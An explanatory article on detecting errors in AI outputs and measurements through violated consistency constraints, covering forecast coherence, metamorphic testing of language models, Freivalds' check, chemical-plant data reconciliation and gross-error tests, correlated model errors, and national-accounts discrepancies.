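# Detecting errors in AI outputs, reward labels and self-reports through violated consistency constraints

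## What a violated constraint proves

A consistency check can find errors in a set of answers when nobody knows the right ones. It relies on a relation that the right answers must satisfy together, such as a sum or a law of probability. If the answers break the relation, at least one of them is wrong. Bookkeepers have long used this method, as have engineers who compare flow meter readings. Researchers now apply it to AI systems, many of whose answers people cannot verify one by one.

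If a forecaster, human or machine, gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning an election, at least one figure is too high. At most one candidate can win, so their chances cannot add up to more than 100%, and these add up to 120%. This holds even if the election is a year away and the polls are worthless.

One sense in which a forecast can be wrong before the event is that another forecast would score better whatever happens. A common scoring rule squares the difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not) and adds up the squares as a penalty. The 60/60 forecast gets a penalty of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 if either of the two candidates wins, and 0.72 if a third candidate wins. A 50/50 forecast gets 0.50 in every case. The forecaster could therefore have done better in every possible outcome without learning anything new about the candidates.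 Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove that this holds generally. If a forecast breaks the laws of probability, some forecast that obeys them will score better whatever happens. If a forecast obeys those laws, no other forecast will score better in every outcome. Their proof covers every continuous scoring rule under which forecasters expect to do best by stating the probability they really hold.

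### The general form

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put the idea in a form that fits almost any task. When several questions stand in some relation P to one another, their correct answers must stand in a relation Q. The correct answer to a question, whether or not anyone knows it, is its *ground truth*, and Q is a *constraint*. In the election case, P is "both questions ask about winning the same single seat" and Q is "the two probabilities add up to no more than one". A tester looks for questions that satisfy P, collects the system's answers and checks whether they satisfy Q. If they do not, at least one answer is wrong, because correct answers would have satisfied Q. The tester needs to know only that the questions satisfy P and that the correct answers to such questions must satisfy Q.

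Software testers had worked out much the same thing decades earlier. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) deals with programs whose output is hard to verify, such as one that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network of two-way roads. It is easy to confirm that the route exists, but hardly practical to confirm that no shorter one does. The tester can run the program again with the start and destination swapped. The shortest distance must be the same in both directions, so two different lengths prove that the program has a bug. The tester can also pick a point along the route and ask for the shortest distance to it and the shortest distance onward, which must add up to the original total. Fluri and colleagues describe their own method as an instance of metamorphic testing. They focus on questions whose answers are beyond human knowledge, whereas the older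 work mostly dealt with answers that were hard to obtain.

A violated constraint proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, but not which one. If a model gives a football team a 50% chance of winning a tournament and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, either figure may be wrong. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) tested such constraints on questions whose answers they already had. They altered the inputs in 36 ways, such as paraphrasing a sentence or adding a typing mistake, and ran about 560,000 tests on three language models from 2023 and 2024. When the answers broke the constraint, the original answer was right about as often as it was wrong (11% of all tests against 10%), so a violation alone was little help in judging whether the original answer was wrong.

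A violation sets a minimum size for the error, but no maximum. The *residual* is the amount by which reported values miss a constraint. In the election case it is 20 percentage points, so one of the two figures must be at least 10 points too high. If the first candidate's real chance is 95% and the rival's is 5%, the forecaster has put the first figure 35 points too low and the second 55 points too high. The residual is still 20 points because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

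A passed check does not show that the answers are right. In 27% of the tests that Cho and colleagues ran, the model's answers satisfied the constraint although the original answer was wrong. These cases make up nearly three quarters of all the wrong original answers. The share rises to around four in five when we exclude the task of naming the relation between two entities, where the dataset often accepts only one of several defensible answers. This is probably because a model that misreads a passage tends to misread its paraphrase in the same way.

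### Kinds of constraint

How much a violation proves also depends on where the rule comes from. A *hard constraint* holds without exception, so every violation proves an error. A *soft constraint* usually holds but has exceptions, so a violation is only evidence of an error.

The clearest hard constraints are identities that hold by definition. A company's assets equal its liabilities plus its equity, because equity is defined as assets minus liabilities. A balance sheet that shows assets of 900, liabilities of 600 and equity of 350 must contain a mistake, whatever the facts about the business.

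Conservation laws are also hard constraints, but they come from physics. When a chemical plant runs steadily, the mass that flows in equals the mass that flows out. The true flows satisfy this exactly, but the meter readings almost never do, because every instrument has some random scatter. The tester therefore has to decide how large a discrepancy is too large to attribute to scatter. A leak or a slowly filling tank also makes the readings disagree, even when every meter is sound. In that case the law still holds, and the tester has left a flow out of the calculation.

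Rules of logic and probability can be checked without instruments. The chance that an event happens and the chance that it does not must sum to one. Similarly, if sentence A implies sentence B, and B contradicts sentence C, then A contradicts C. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a language system of the time broke this rule on the sentences "John is on a train to Berlin", "John is traveling to Berlin" and "John is having lunch in Berlin". Another system scored about 90% on a standard test that marks such judgements separately, but its answers broke the rule in about 46% of the sentence triples to which it applied.

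A violation of invariance under rewording is weaker evidence of an error. Two questions that mean the same thing have the same answer, but a reworded question may not mean the same thing as the original. Three researchers on Cho and colleagues' project checked 967 violations by hand and judged 62% of them to be real faults in the model. They drew the same number from every combination of model, task and alteration, so the 62% is an average across kinds of test, and the share among all violations could be different. Most of the false alarms came from alterations that changed too much or too little. One automatic misspelling turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile, which a model could reasonably fail to answer. Other false alarms arose because the software that compared two answers did not recognise that they meant the same thing. The researchers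 contrast this with the rule that x² equals (−x)², where a false alarm is impossible because both the change to the input and the comparison of the outputs are exact. Some invariances outside mathematics are equally exact. Swapping the two sides in a chess position, so that White has Black's pieces and Black has White's, produces an equivalent position, and a chess program should evaluate it accordingly.

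The last kind of constraint is a norm of coherent choice, such as transitivity, under which someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. This is a standard for choosing well and doesn't describe A, B and C themselves. A cycle of preferences proves a mistake only if we also assume that there is a single true ranking. If there is no such ranking, a person may prefer A to B for its accuracy and C to A for its clarity without being mistaken about either. Transitivity is therefore best treated as a soft constraint, which matters for *reward labels*, the judgements of which output is better that developers use to train AI models.

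Testers have to choose between hard and soft constraints. Fluri and colleagues mainly use hard ones because they would rather find fewer faults and have each one be real. But they also used reworded questions, and although they removed the bad paraphrases by hand, they concede that some may remain. When a tester is unsure that the inputs meet a hard constraint's condition, a violation is only soft evidence of an error.

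### Trusted quantities

The points above concern failed checks. The evidence from a passed check varies far more in strength, from almost worthless to nearly conclusive, and an old arithmetic trick shows why.

Casting out nines is an arithmetic check at least a thousand years old. To check that 17 × 24 = 408, you replace each number with the sum of its digits, repeating until a single digit remains. So 17 becomes 8, 24 becomes 6, and 408 becomes 12 and then 3. Multiplying 8 by 6 gives 48, which becomes 12 and then also 3, so the answer passes. The method works because a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by nine, and the remainder of a product depends only on the remainders of its factors. The wrong answer 409 would reduce to 4 and fail. But a wrong answer passes if it differs from the correct one by a multiple of nine, as 480 does, since it differs from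 408 by 72. Swapping two digits, an easy slip to make, always produces such a difference, so the check never catches it.

Unlike the election example, this check uses numbers given in the problem, 17 and 24, which the person doing the multiplication did not supply and cannot change. A value of this sort is a *trusted quantity*. Because these numbers are trusted, a failed check shows that the product is wrong, assuming that the checker added the digits correctly. A pass is also some evidence that the product is right, because a wrong answer picked at random would fail about eight times in nine. In the 60/60 forecast, both figures come from the forecaster, and there is no trusted quantity to check them against. Marking an exam against an answer key is the extreme case. Li and colleagues point out that a known answer is itself a constraint, which requires the output to equal the label, so ordinary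 error is a special case of inconsistency.

Casting out nines misses the same wrong answers every time. In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found how to remove that weakness when checking a much larger calculation, the multiplication of two matrices (square tables of numbers). To test a claim that the product of A and B is C, the checker draws a random vector r, a column of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the final result with C times r. If the claim is true, the two always agree.

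If the claim is false, they disagree at least half the time. Let D be the difference between the true product and C. Since C is wrong, D has a non-zero entry in some row i and column j. If we hold every entry of r fixed except the jth, row i of D times r equals a fixed number when the jth entry is 0, and that number plus the non-zero entry when it is 1. These can't both be zero, so at least one vector in every such pair reveals the error. For instance, if A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If someone reports 51 in place of 50, the check passes on two of the four possible vectors, (0, 0) and (1, 0), and fails on the other two, (0, 1) and (1, 1).

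Each new draw at least halves the chance that a false claim goes undetected, so after 20 draws the chance is below one in a million. Each draw takes three multiplications of a matrix by a vector. For matrices with n rows, each multiplication takes roughly n² steps, against n³ for computing the product by the standard method. *Maverick* (2026) is a paper on verifying the computations of language models, which consist largely of matrix products. It uses a version in which the entries of r are drawn from a finite number system, so the probability that a false product passes a single draw is at most one divided by the size of that system.

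This works only if the checker knows A and B and the claimant commits to C before seeing r. The first requirement matters in practice when a company keeps its model's internal numbers secret. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) notes that a cryptographic commitment, which keeps the numbers hidden but stops the company from changing them later, does not by itself let an auditor run Freivalds' check. The auditor also needs the numbers themselves or some further proof about them.

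Another check is whether the probabilities a model gives to an event and its negation sum to one. A model that answers 50% to every question passes. So does a model that gives 90% to an event whose real chance is 10%, as long as it gives 10% to the event not happening. Repeating the check a thousand times would not catch these errors, because the two probabilities would still sum to one each time. A pass does show that the model handles negation properly, which is worth knowing, but it is almost no evidence that the forecasts are accurate.

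Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, state the general condition that a passed check counts as evidence for a claim only if a false claim would have had a known chance of failing, however the model answers. In their example, a conference organiser reviews a schedule that a language model has drawn up and declared free of conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, draws one at random, and checks it against fixed records of speaker and room availability. The records are trusted quantities and the model cannot influence the draw, so the condition holds. Even so, the evidence can build up slowly. If one of 100 requirements is violated, each draw misses it 99% of the time, and the organiser needs 299 draws that all pass to push the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. Checking all 100 requirements would be less work. Freivalds' check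 avoids this problem because a single wrong entry, even among millions, makes the comparison fail for at least half of all possible vectors.

Between these cases are checks that add a very small amount of outside knowledge. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains one that the computer scientists Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised for programs that compute the remainder when one number is divided by another. Part of the test draws two random numbers and checks whether the program's remainders for them add up, after wrapping round at the divisor, to its remainder for their sum. This compares the program's outputs only with one another, so a program that prints 0 for every input always passes, since 0 + 0 = 0. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) explains that a program that nearly always passes a test of this type must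 be close to some function with the additive property, which need not be the intended one. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld therefore added a test of neighbouring inputs. When the input goes up by one, the remainder must also go up by one or return to zero. The program that always prints 0 fails this test at once, because the size of the step comes from the definition of a remainder and not from the program.

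## Residuals and gross errors: how chemical plants test their meters

A chemical plant is a network of reactors, tanks and distillation columns joined by pipes, and meters record the flow through many of the pipes every few minutes. Even when the plant runs steadily, the measured flows into and out of a unit do not balance exactly, because every meter has *random error*, a small, unsystematic scatter in its readings. An imbalance can also come from a leaking pipe or from a *gross error*, which is a large or systematic meter fault such as bad calibration. The engineer has to work out the cause from the imbalance alone.

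Suppose a pipe splits in two. The meter on the inflow reads 100 tonnes an hour and the meters on the two outflows read 61 and 42, so 3 more tonnes an hour seem to leave than enter. Whether this matters depends on the meters' precision. Suppose the standard deviation, the typical size of the random error, is 2 tonnes an hour for the inflow meter and 1 for each outflow meter. If the errors are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add, so the imbalance has a standard deviation of √(4 + 1 + 1), or about 2.45. An imbalance of 3 is 1.2 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce one at least that large more than a fifth of the time. An imbalance of 12 would be 4.9 standard deviations, and chance would produce one at least that large about once in a million readings.

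Engineers also need a single set of flows that adds up. *Reconciliation* makes the smallest adjustments to the readings, weighted by reliability, that satisfy the constraints. Here it raises the inflow by 2, to 102, and lowers each outflow by 0.5, to 60.5 and 41.5. The inflow meter is the least precise. Its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is four times that of either outflow meter, so its reading is adjusted four times as much.

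### The model

*Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks* (Tamhane and Mah, 1985) sets out the method for a plant of any size. Let y be the list of readings, η the list of true flows and e the list of errors, so that y = η + e. The diagonal of a matrix Σ holds the variance of each meter's random error, and the other entries are covariances, which measure how much two meters' errors vary together.

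The constraints take the form Cη = d. Each row of the matrix C is one balance, with +1 for a pipe that enters the unit, −1 for a pipe that leaves it and 0 for all other pipes. The list d holds known constants, which are usually zero. For the pipe that splits in two, C is the single row (1, −1, −1) and d is 0.

The residual is w = Cy − d. If we replace y with η + e, the true flows disappear, because Cη = d, and what remains is w = Ce. This is why the method works without ground truth. When there are no gross errors, w averages zero and has covariance CΣCᵀ, whatever the true flows are. (The raised T means that rows and columns change places.) The reconciled flows ŷ are the values that satisfy the constraints and minimise the squared adjustments, each weighted by the precision of the meter:

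ŷ = y − ΣCᵀ(CΣCᵀ)⁻¹w

Many pipes have no meter. Engineers merge the two units that such a pipe joins and write one balance around the pair, so each unmetered flow usually leaves one fewer balance. The remaining balances are the *redundancy*, the constraints beyond those needed to work out the unknown flows. If none remain, any readings would fit the constraints, so engineers have nothing to test them against.

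### Three tests

The global test asks whether the residuals as a whole are too large for chance. Its statistic is

χ² = wᵀ(CΣCᵀ)⁻¹w

The global test uses a sum of squared residuals, adjusted for their different sizes and for the tendency of balances that share a meter to fail together. If the random errors follow the normal distribution (the bell curve) and there are no gross errors, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are balances. Engineers suspect a gross error when the statistic exceeds a threshold that random errors alone would exceed only 5% of the time, which is 7.815 for three balances. The test does not show where the fault lies.

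The nodal test checks each balance separately by dividing the residual wᵢ by its standard deviation, the square root of the i-th diagonal entry of CΣCᵀ. A high score points to a problem at one unit in the plant, but the cause may be any meter around that unit or a leak inside it.

The measurement test gives a score to each meter. Let cᵢ be the column of C that belongs to meter i, which lists the balances that its reading enters, and write Ω for (CΣCᵀ)⁻¹. The score is

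zᵢ = −cᵢᵀΩw / √(cᵢᵀΩcᵢ)

An error in meter i would produce residuals in proportion to cᵢ, and the score measures how closely the actual residuals resemble that pattern. When the meters' errors are uncorrelated, the score equals the adjustment that reconciliation makes to the reading, divided by the standard deviation of that adjustment. A positive score means the meter reads lower than the balances imply. Tamhane showed in 1982 that this version of the test is the best of its kind for finding a single gross error.

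Testing many meters at once raises the risk of a false alarm. Four independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would have at least one 19% of the time. Engineers therefore use a stricter threshold for each meter. With four meters it is 2.491 standard deviations, up from 1.96 with one.

### A unit with four streams

Tamhane and Mah compare the tests on a small example that D. L. Ripps published in 1965. Two streams enter a unit and two leave it, each a mixture of the same three substances. Ripps assumed that the composition of every stream is known exactly. For example, the first substance makes up 10% of stream 1, 60% of stream 2, 20% of stream 3 and 70% of stream 4. No reaction takes place, so each substance must balance separately, which gives three balances for four flow readings. The compositions are trusted here because they do not come from the flow meters.

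| Stream | Reading | Standard deviation | Reconciled flow | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (in) | 0.1858 | 0.017 | 0.1676 | −1.08 |
| 2 (in) | 4.7935 | 0.050 | 4.8593 | 2.73 |
| 3 (out) | 1.2295 | 0.024 | 1.1730 | −2.62 |
| 4 (out) | 3.8800 | 0.200 | 3.8538 | −0.13 |

The flows are in thousands of pound-moles an hour, a unit that counts molecules. The three residuals are −0.0672, −0.0059 and −0.0571. The global statistic is 8.455, above the threshold of 7.815, so there is probably a gross error somewhere. In the measurement test, the statistics for meters 2 and 3 exceed the threshold of 2.491, and those for meters 1 and 4 do not.

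Engineers can cross-check this by leaving out one meter at a time and recalculating the global statistic. It drops to 0.964 without meter 2 and to 1.570 without meter 3, both well below the threshold of 5.992 for the two remaining balances. It drops only to 7.295 without meter 1 and to 8.437 without meter 4, both still above the threshold. Apart from rounding, each drop equals the square of that meter's score, so the two methods rank the meters in the same order.

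Tamhane and Mah suspect both meters 2 and 3 and leave the decision to the engineer. But removing either one clears the alarm, so a single fault would also explain the readings. If only meter 2 is faulty, its true flow, estimated from the other three readings, is about 5.08, and the meter reads about 6% low. If only meter 3 is faulty, its true flow is about 1.16, and the meter reads about 6% high. Removing meters in pairs does not identify which are faulty. Removing meters 1 and 3 gives the lowest statistic, 0.147, although removing meter 1 alone barely lowers it.

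The nodal test misses the problem. Its scores are 0.47, 0.24 and 1.26, all below the threshold of about 2.39 for three balances. Tamhane and Mah attribute this to the errors in meters 2 and 3 nearly canceling, but that does not fit the reconciled flows in this example. Errors can cancel when an inflow meter and an outflow meter are wrong in the same direction, as when both read 5 tonnes high in the pipe that splits in two. Here, meter 2 is on an inflow and reads low, while meter 3 is on an outflow and reads high, so both errors push the balance in the same direction.

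A better explanation is the noise in meter 4, which is by far the least precise meter. This noise accounts for 95%, 63% and 79% of the variance of the three residuals, so any one residual could easily be this large by chance. All three together are unlikely to arise this way, because an error in meter 4 would change them in the fixed ratio 7 to 1 to 2. Subtracting 3.5 times the third residual from the first cancels the error in meter 4, and the result is 2.6 standard deviations from zero. The global and measurement tests use such combinations automatically.

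### Faults that the balances cannot locate

If nobody knows the compositions, the only constraint left is that total inflow equals total outflow. The readings miss it by 0.130, with a standard deviation of 0.208, so all four meters get a score with an absolute value of 0.625. The scores no longer distinguish the meters, and they are too low to indicate a fault. The readings have not changed, so the whole difference comes from losing the other two balances.

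Tamhane and Mah prove that meters i and j get scores of the same size for every set of readings and every Σ if and only if their columns in C are proportional, so that cⱼ = ρcᵢ for some nonzero number ρ. An engineer then cannot tell the meters apart, because an error of size ρ in meter i produces the same residuals as an error of size 1 in meter j. With a single balance, every column is one number, so all columns are proportional. In a larger network, two columns are proportional whenever their pipes join the same two units. More precise meters do not help. The engineer needs another constraint in which the two readings appear in a different ratio.

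A leak creates the same ambiguity. Bagajewicz (2003), in *Data Reconciliation and Instrumentation Upgrade*, gives the example of a unit with one inflow, metered at 100, and one outflow, metered at 95. There may be a leak of 5, the inflow meter may read 5 too high, or the outflow meter may read 5 too low. Algebraically, a leak is an unmetered outflow whose column may be proportional to a meter's column. According to Bagajewicz, commercial software at the time considered only faulty meters.

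Tamhane and Mah's largest example, an ammonia plant, has two readings of this kind. Nitrogen and hydrogen, with a little argon as an impurity, enter a reactor, where one molecule of nitrogen and three of hydrogen form two of ammonia. A separator removes the ammonia. A splitter then discards about 2% of the remaining gas, so that argon does not build up, and sends the rest back to the reactor. The plant has 17 constraints and 13 unmetered quantities, which leaves four balances to test the eight readings.

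The global statistic is 15.78, above the threshold of 9.49. Two hydrogen meters, one on the feed and one on the gas that leaves the separator, tie for the highest score in the measurement test, at 3.92. They tie because both readings enter only the overall hydrogen balance, which makes their columns proportional. The meters show 62 moles of ammonia a second, which takes 93 moles of hydrogen to make. The splitter should discard about 4 more moles of hydrogen, 2% of the 205 that leave the separator. So the feed should contain about 97 moles of hydrogen a second, but its meter reads 89.

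When Tamhane and Mah ignore the feed meter, the global statistic falls to 0.29 and the estimate of the feed becomes 98 moles a second. When they ignore the other hydrogen meter instead, the statistic falls to exactly the same value, but the estimated flow from the separator is −273 moles a second. If the feed is only 89, the splitter would have to discard a negative amount of hydrogen to make up the difference. Flows cannot be negative, so the fault must be in the feed meter. The nitrogen feed meter, which scores 3.18, may be faulty as well. The rule that flows cannot be negative is not among the balances in C, and the standard formulas ignore it.

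The same example shows that a test can pass because it has too few constraints. Three of the 17 constraints require the splitter to discard the same fraction of nitrogen, hydrogen and argon. Without them, only one balance is left, the global statistic drops to 0.08, and every test passes despite the same faulty reading. The only remaining sign of the error is an impossible discarded hydrogen flow of −4 moles a second, which no test checks.

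### Errors that no balance can detect

Some errors leave no trace at all. Let δ be the list of gross errors, with a zero for every sound meter. The residual becomes

w = C(η + e + δ) − d = Ce + Cδ

If Cδ = 0, the gross errors δ do not change the residual, and δ is an *undetectable error*. All three tests use the readings only through w, so changing the threshold or using a better statistic of w would not detect it. Taking more readings from the same meters would not help either, as long as the errors stay the same.

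The most common case is a shared percentage error. If the constants in d are all zero and every meter reads 10% high, then δ = 0.1η and Cδ = 0.1Cη = 0, so every balance still holds. This could happen if technicians calibrated all the meters against the same faulty reference. In general, n readings with p independent balances leave n − p independent patterns of undetectable error. Ripps's example has four readings and three balances, so the shared percentage error is the only such pattern. Every other combination of errors changes at least one residual, although random scatter may hide the change.

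Knowing one of the flows from a trusted outside source removes this blind spot, because that flow moves into d, which is then no longer zero. If all the readings are 10% high, the balance containing that flow is now off by 10% of the known value. Oil producers often have such a figure. Sjulstad, Monteiro and Grimstad (2024) explain in *Flow Fusion* that the meter used to determine sales and taxes must meet strict accuracy requirements, and that the flows from the individual wells have to add up to the total.

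Undetectable errors also explain why engineers sometimes find a fault but cannot choose between several accounts of it. Bagajewicz describes a small plant with a loop, in which flow 2 leaves the first unit, part of it branches off as flow 5, and this returns to the first unit as flow 4. The meters on these pipes read 18, 7 and 4. The remaining meters are sound. Three different pairs of faulty meters account for the readings perfectly:

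| | Flow 2 | Flow 5 | Flow 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 18 | 7 | 4 |
| True flows if meters 4 and 5 are faulty | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| True flows if meters 2 and 4 are faulty | 19 | 7 | 7 |
| True flows if meters 2 and 5 are faulty | 16 | 4 | 4 |

Each row of true flows differs from the others by the same amount in all three pipes. Adding one unit of flow all the way around the loop keeps every balance satisfied, so it is an undetectable error. Any two accounts that differ by an undetectable error fit the data equally well. Bagajewicz concludes that software should list all the equally good accounts instead of reporting only one.

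### How well the tests perform

When meters have only random errors, reconciliation makes the figures more accurate. Narasimhan and Bhatt (2015), in *Deconstructing Principal Component Analysis Using a Data Reconciliation Perspective*, simulated 1,000 sets of readings from a plant with six pipes and four balances. Reconciliation cut the typical error by 28% to 61%, depending on the pipe. With meters on only three of the pipes, one of the three readings did not improve. Working out the unmetered flows from the balances left no balance that contained this reading, so a gross error in it would have been undetectable.

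When one reading contains a gross error, reconciliation makes the accurate readings worse by spreading the error over them. Suppose the true flows in the pipe that splits in two are 100, 60 and 40, and the last meter is broken and reads 52 while the others are exactly right. Reconciliation turns 100, 60 and 52 into 108, 58 and 50. These figures balance, but the inflow, which was correct, is now 8 tonnes too high. Özyurt and Pike (2004), in *Theory and practice of simultaneous data reconciliation and gross error detection*, call this effect "smearing" and note that a single gross error is enough to undermine the method. They recommend formulas that give very large errors less weight. Engineers who keep the standard formula have to find and remove the faulty readings before reconciling.

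Gross errors are hard to find unless they are large. Mah, Stanley and Downing simulated a network of 61 pipes in 1976, and a nodal test appeared effective for errors of 20% or more, according to a summary of their paper by Greg Stanley and Associates. Gerber, Auret and Aldrich (2014), in *The Application of Classification Methods to the Gross Error Detection Problem*, simulated a unit that separates one stream into two and added gross errors of up to five standard deviations to the readings. The measurement test often missed these errors, partly because its formula is exact only for sums and differences, while their constraints multiply flows by concentrations.

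Gerber and colleagues also trained statistical classifiers on simulated readings with known fault locations. They compared each classifier with the measurement test at the same false-alarm rate. For errors of one or two standard deviations, the measurement test was usually slightly better. For errors of five standard deviations, the best classifier detected a fault 22 percentage points more often and located it 35 points more often. Labelled examples of past faults can therefore make up for some of the measurement test's weakness. However, they trained and tested the classifiers on only one simulated plant in one operating state.

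Data from a Norwegian oil field support the same conclusion. Each well has three sources of flow figures: a physical meter, a physics simulation and a machine-learning model. For parts of a ten-day period in 2021, the simulation for one well showed no flow while the well was open and producing. The measurement test flagged the simulation, but it also flagged the two accurate sources, because the zero readings had pulled the reconciled flow below their figures. Sjulstad and colleagues could single out the simulation only with extra rules, such as removing a flagged source only if its figure is also implausibly low for a well that should be producing. They say the measurement test is known for its many false alarms, but they use it because it is simple and fast and can locate faults.

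### What must hold for AI outputs

The same formulas give residuals and scores when y holds a model's answers to related numerical questions instead of meter readings. For the results to mean the same thing, we must know the constraints and the typical size of the errors. Gross errors must also be few, and the errors must be independent or related in a way we know.

Known constraints are the easiest of these to find. Many come from accounting identities and the laws of probability, and the differences between options' scores must sum to zero around a loop of comparisons. Each constraint determines a row of C and an entry of d. The constraint that a reworded question should get the same answer is in doubt, as a mass balance is in a plant that may have a leak.

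Having enough constraints is harder. Many consistency checks on AI systems compare two or three answers through a single relation. Like an engineer who has only the total balance, the tester then gets the same score for every answer and can't tell which is wrong. To locate an error, a tester needs several overlapping constraints in which the suspect answers appear in different proportions. Narasimhan and Bhatt show that engineers can also learn the constraints from past readings, but only if those readings contain no gross errors. A tester who tried this with a model's own answers might mistake the model's habitual errors for constraints.

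The size of the errors is much less certain. A tester can detect a broken hard constraint without knowing it, but needs it to tell a rounding error from a serious fault and to decide which answer to adjust. Engineers estimate it from sensor manuals, past data and tests against better meters, yet Tamhane and Mah still list estimating Σ among the unsolved problems. With a language model, a tester could ask the same question many times and measure how much the answers vary, but this misses errors that are the same every time. If the model's answers are always 90% when the right answer is 10%, the measured variation is zero, and reconciliation would treat that answer as perfectly reliable and adjust all the others to fit it.

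A better approach is to measure a model's errors on questions with known answers, much as oil companies compare their meters with well tests. This assumes that the errors are about as large on questions nobody can answer, which are likely to be harder. National accountants, who face a similar lack of information, often assign reliability weights by judgement. The threshold for flagging an error also depends on how errors are distributed. Özyurt and Pike calculate that a threshold which chance would exceed only 3% of the time is 2.16 units of scale if errors follow the normal distribution, and 21 units if they follow the Cauchy distribution, under which extreme values are common. A model that is usually close but occasionally invents a figure may be nearer to the Cauchy case, in which a threshold taken from the normal distribution would be too low.

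Gross errors are also unlikely to be rare in AI outputs. The measurement test works best when only one meter among many is faulty, and plants mostly meet that condition because they repair broken meters. In Cho and colleagues' tests, 37% of the original answers were wrong according to the answer keys. At that rate, if errors were independent, a constraint linking three answers would contain at least one wrong answer about 75% of the time and two or more about 30% of the time. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such material, but consistency checks are most useful on questions near the limit of a model's ability, where mistakes are likely to be common.

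The remaining assumption is that errors are independent. The formulas can handle correlated errors if Σ includes the correlations, as it does in the ammonia example for readings from the same stream. The tests can give wrong results if errors have correlations that nobody has measured.

Within a single model, the random part of the error seems to cause little trouble. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, had small language models answer the same sets of questions 30 to 100 times and looked for groups of questions that tended to be right or wrong together. When every answer had its own random seed (the number that starts the random choice of words), none of the 12 runs showed a group. Groups appeared when the questions in one pass shared a seed or a set of worked examples, so a tester should avoid sharing either. The method could easily have missed a group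 of fewer than ten questions. More importantly, it measures only how answers vary from one attempt to the next. A false belief that a model holds on every attempt produces no variation, and it may affect dozens of related answers in the same way.

Asking several models instead of one does not remove the problem, because their errors are correlated too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. If that pattern continues, better models will make fewer errors, but when two of them are wrong, they will more often give the same wrong answer.

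*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found similar overlap in forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, gave probabilities for 568 events whose outcomes were known, and the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 (1 would be a perfect match). That figure probably overstates how many flaws the models share, because when something unlikely happens, all forecasters who thought it unlikely are wrong in the same direction, however independently they reasoned. All three models also overestimated the probability of "yes" by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, which is clearer evidence of a shared flaw.

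Shared training data is one likely cause. All the large models learn from much of the same public text, so a mistake that is common in that text can reach all of them. Spiro also suggests similar fine-tuning and architecture, but did not try to separate the three. Other causes can produce similar errors. When Ali compared 24 models on multiple-choice questions, the strongest pattern in their errors, apart from overall skill, came from a preference for certain answer letters, and that pattern depended largely on one small model.

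Whether a check can find a shared error depends on Cδ. Suppose two models both estimate an event's probability 10 points too high. The constraint that their answers should be equal has the row (1, −1), so the errors cancel. A single model that leans towards "yes" however the question is put may overestimate both the event and its negation by 10 points. The constraint that the two probabilities sum to one has the row (1, 1), so these errors add up to a detectable residual of 20 points. But a false belief about the event itself tends to raise one probability and lower the other by the same amount, so the sum stays at one. A second model that learned the same false belief from the same text will agree with both answers.

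## Reconciliation: what national accountants do with figures that disagree

Statistical offices can measure an economy's output in two ways. Gross domestic product (GDP), as the United States measures it, adds up spending on finished goods and services, including exports and subtracting imports. Gross domestic income (GDI) adds up the incomes that people and businesses earn by producing those goods and services, plus taxes on production less subsidies. The two totals must be equal because whatever one party spends, another receives. If customers spend £100 at a barber's shop, the shop pays wages, rent and tax from that money, and the owner keeps the rest as profit. Because profit is defined as what remains, the equality is a hard constraint.

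Estimates of total spending and total income should be equal, but they never quite are. The difference is called the *statistical discrepancy*, a residual like the imbalance around a chemical reactor. For the third quarter of 2025, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, or BEA (2025), first estimated that spending had grown at an annual rate of 4.3% after inflation and income at 2.4%. *The Role of Profits and Income in the Statistical Discrepancy* (Rassier, 2011), a draft for the bureau's advisory committee, gives several reasons for such gaps. Statisticians estimate the two totals from largely separate sources, all of them incomplete. Tax returns and company accounts, which supply much of the income data, don't define profit as economists do, so the bureau has to adjust them. It also removes seasonal patterns and fills in missing periods differently for spending and income.

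### Adjusting the less reliable figure more

In *The Precision of National Income Estimates*, Stone, Champernowne and Meade (1942) proposed making such figures agree by adjusting the less reliable ones more. Their method uses the same weighted least-squares formula as chemical engineers do. The accountant has to supply a *reliability weight* for every figure, ideally based on the variance of its error.

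Suppose a country's spending is estimated at 1,020 with a standard error of 10, and its income at 1,000 with a standard error of 20. The variances are 100 and 400, so spending gets one fifth of the adjustment and income gets four fifths. Spending falls by 4 and income rises by 16, so both become 1,016. If the two errors are independent, the gap has a standard error of √(100 + 400), or 22.4. The gap of 20 is therefore 0.89 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time, so it isn't evidence of a gross error.

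If the weights are right, the reconciled figure is also slightly more accurate than either original, with a standard error of √80, or about 8.9. A simple average of the two originals would be 1,010, with a standard error of 11.2, so it would be less accurate than the spending figure alone.

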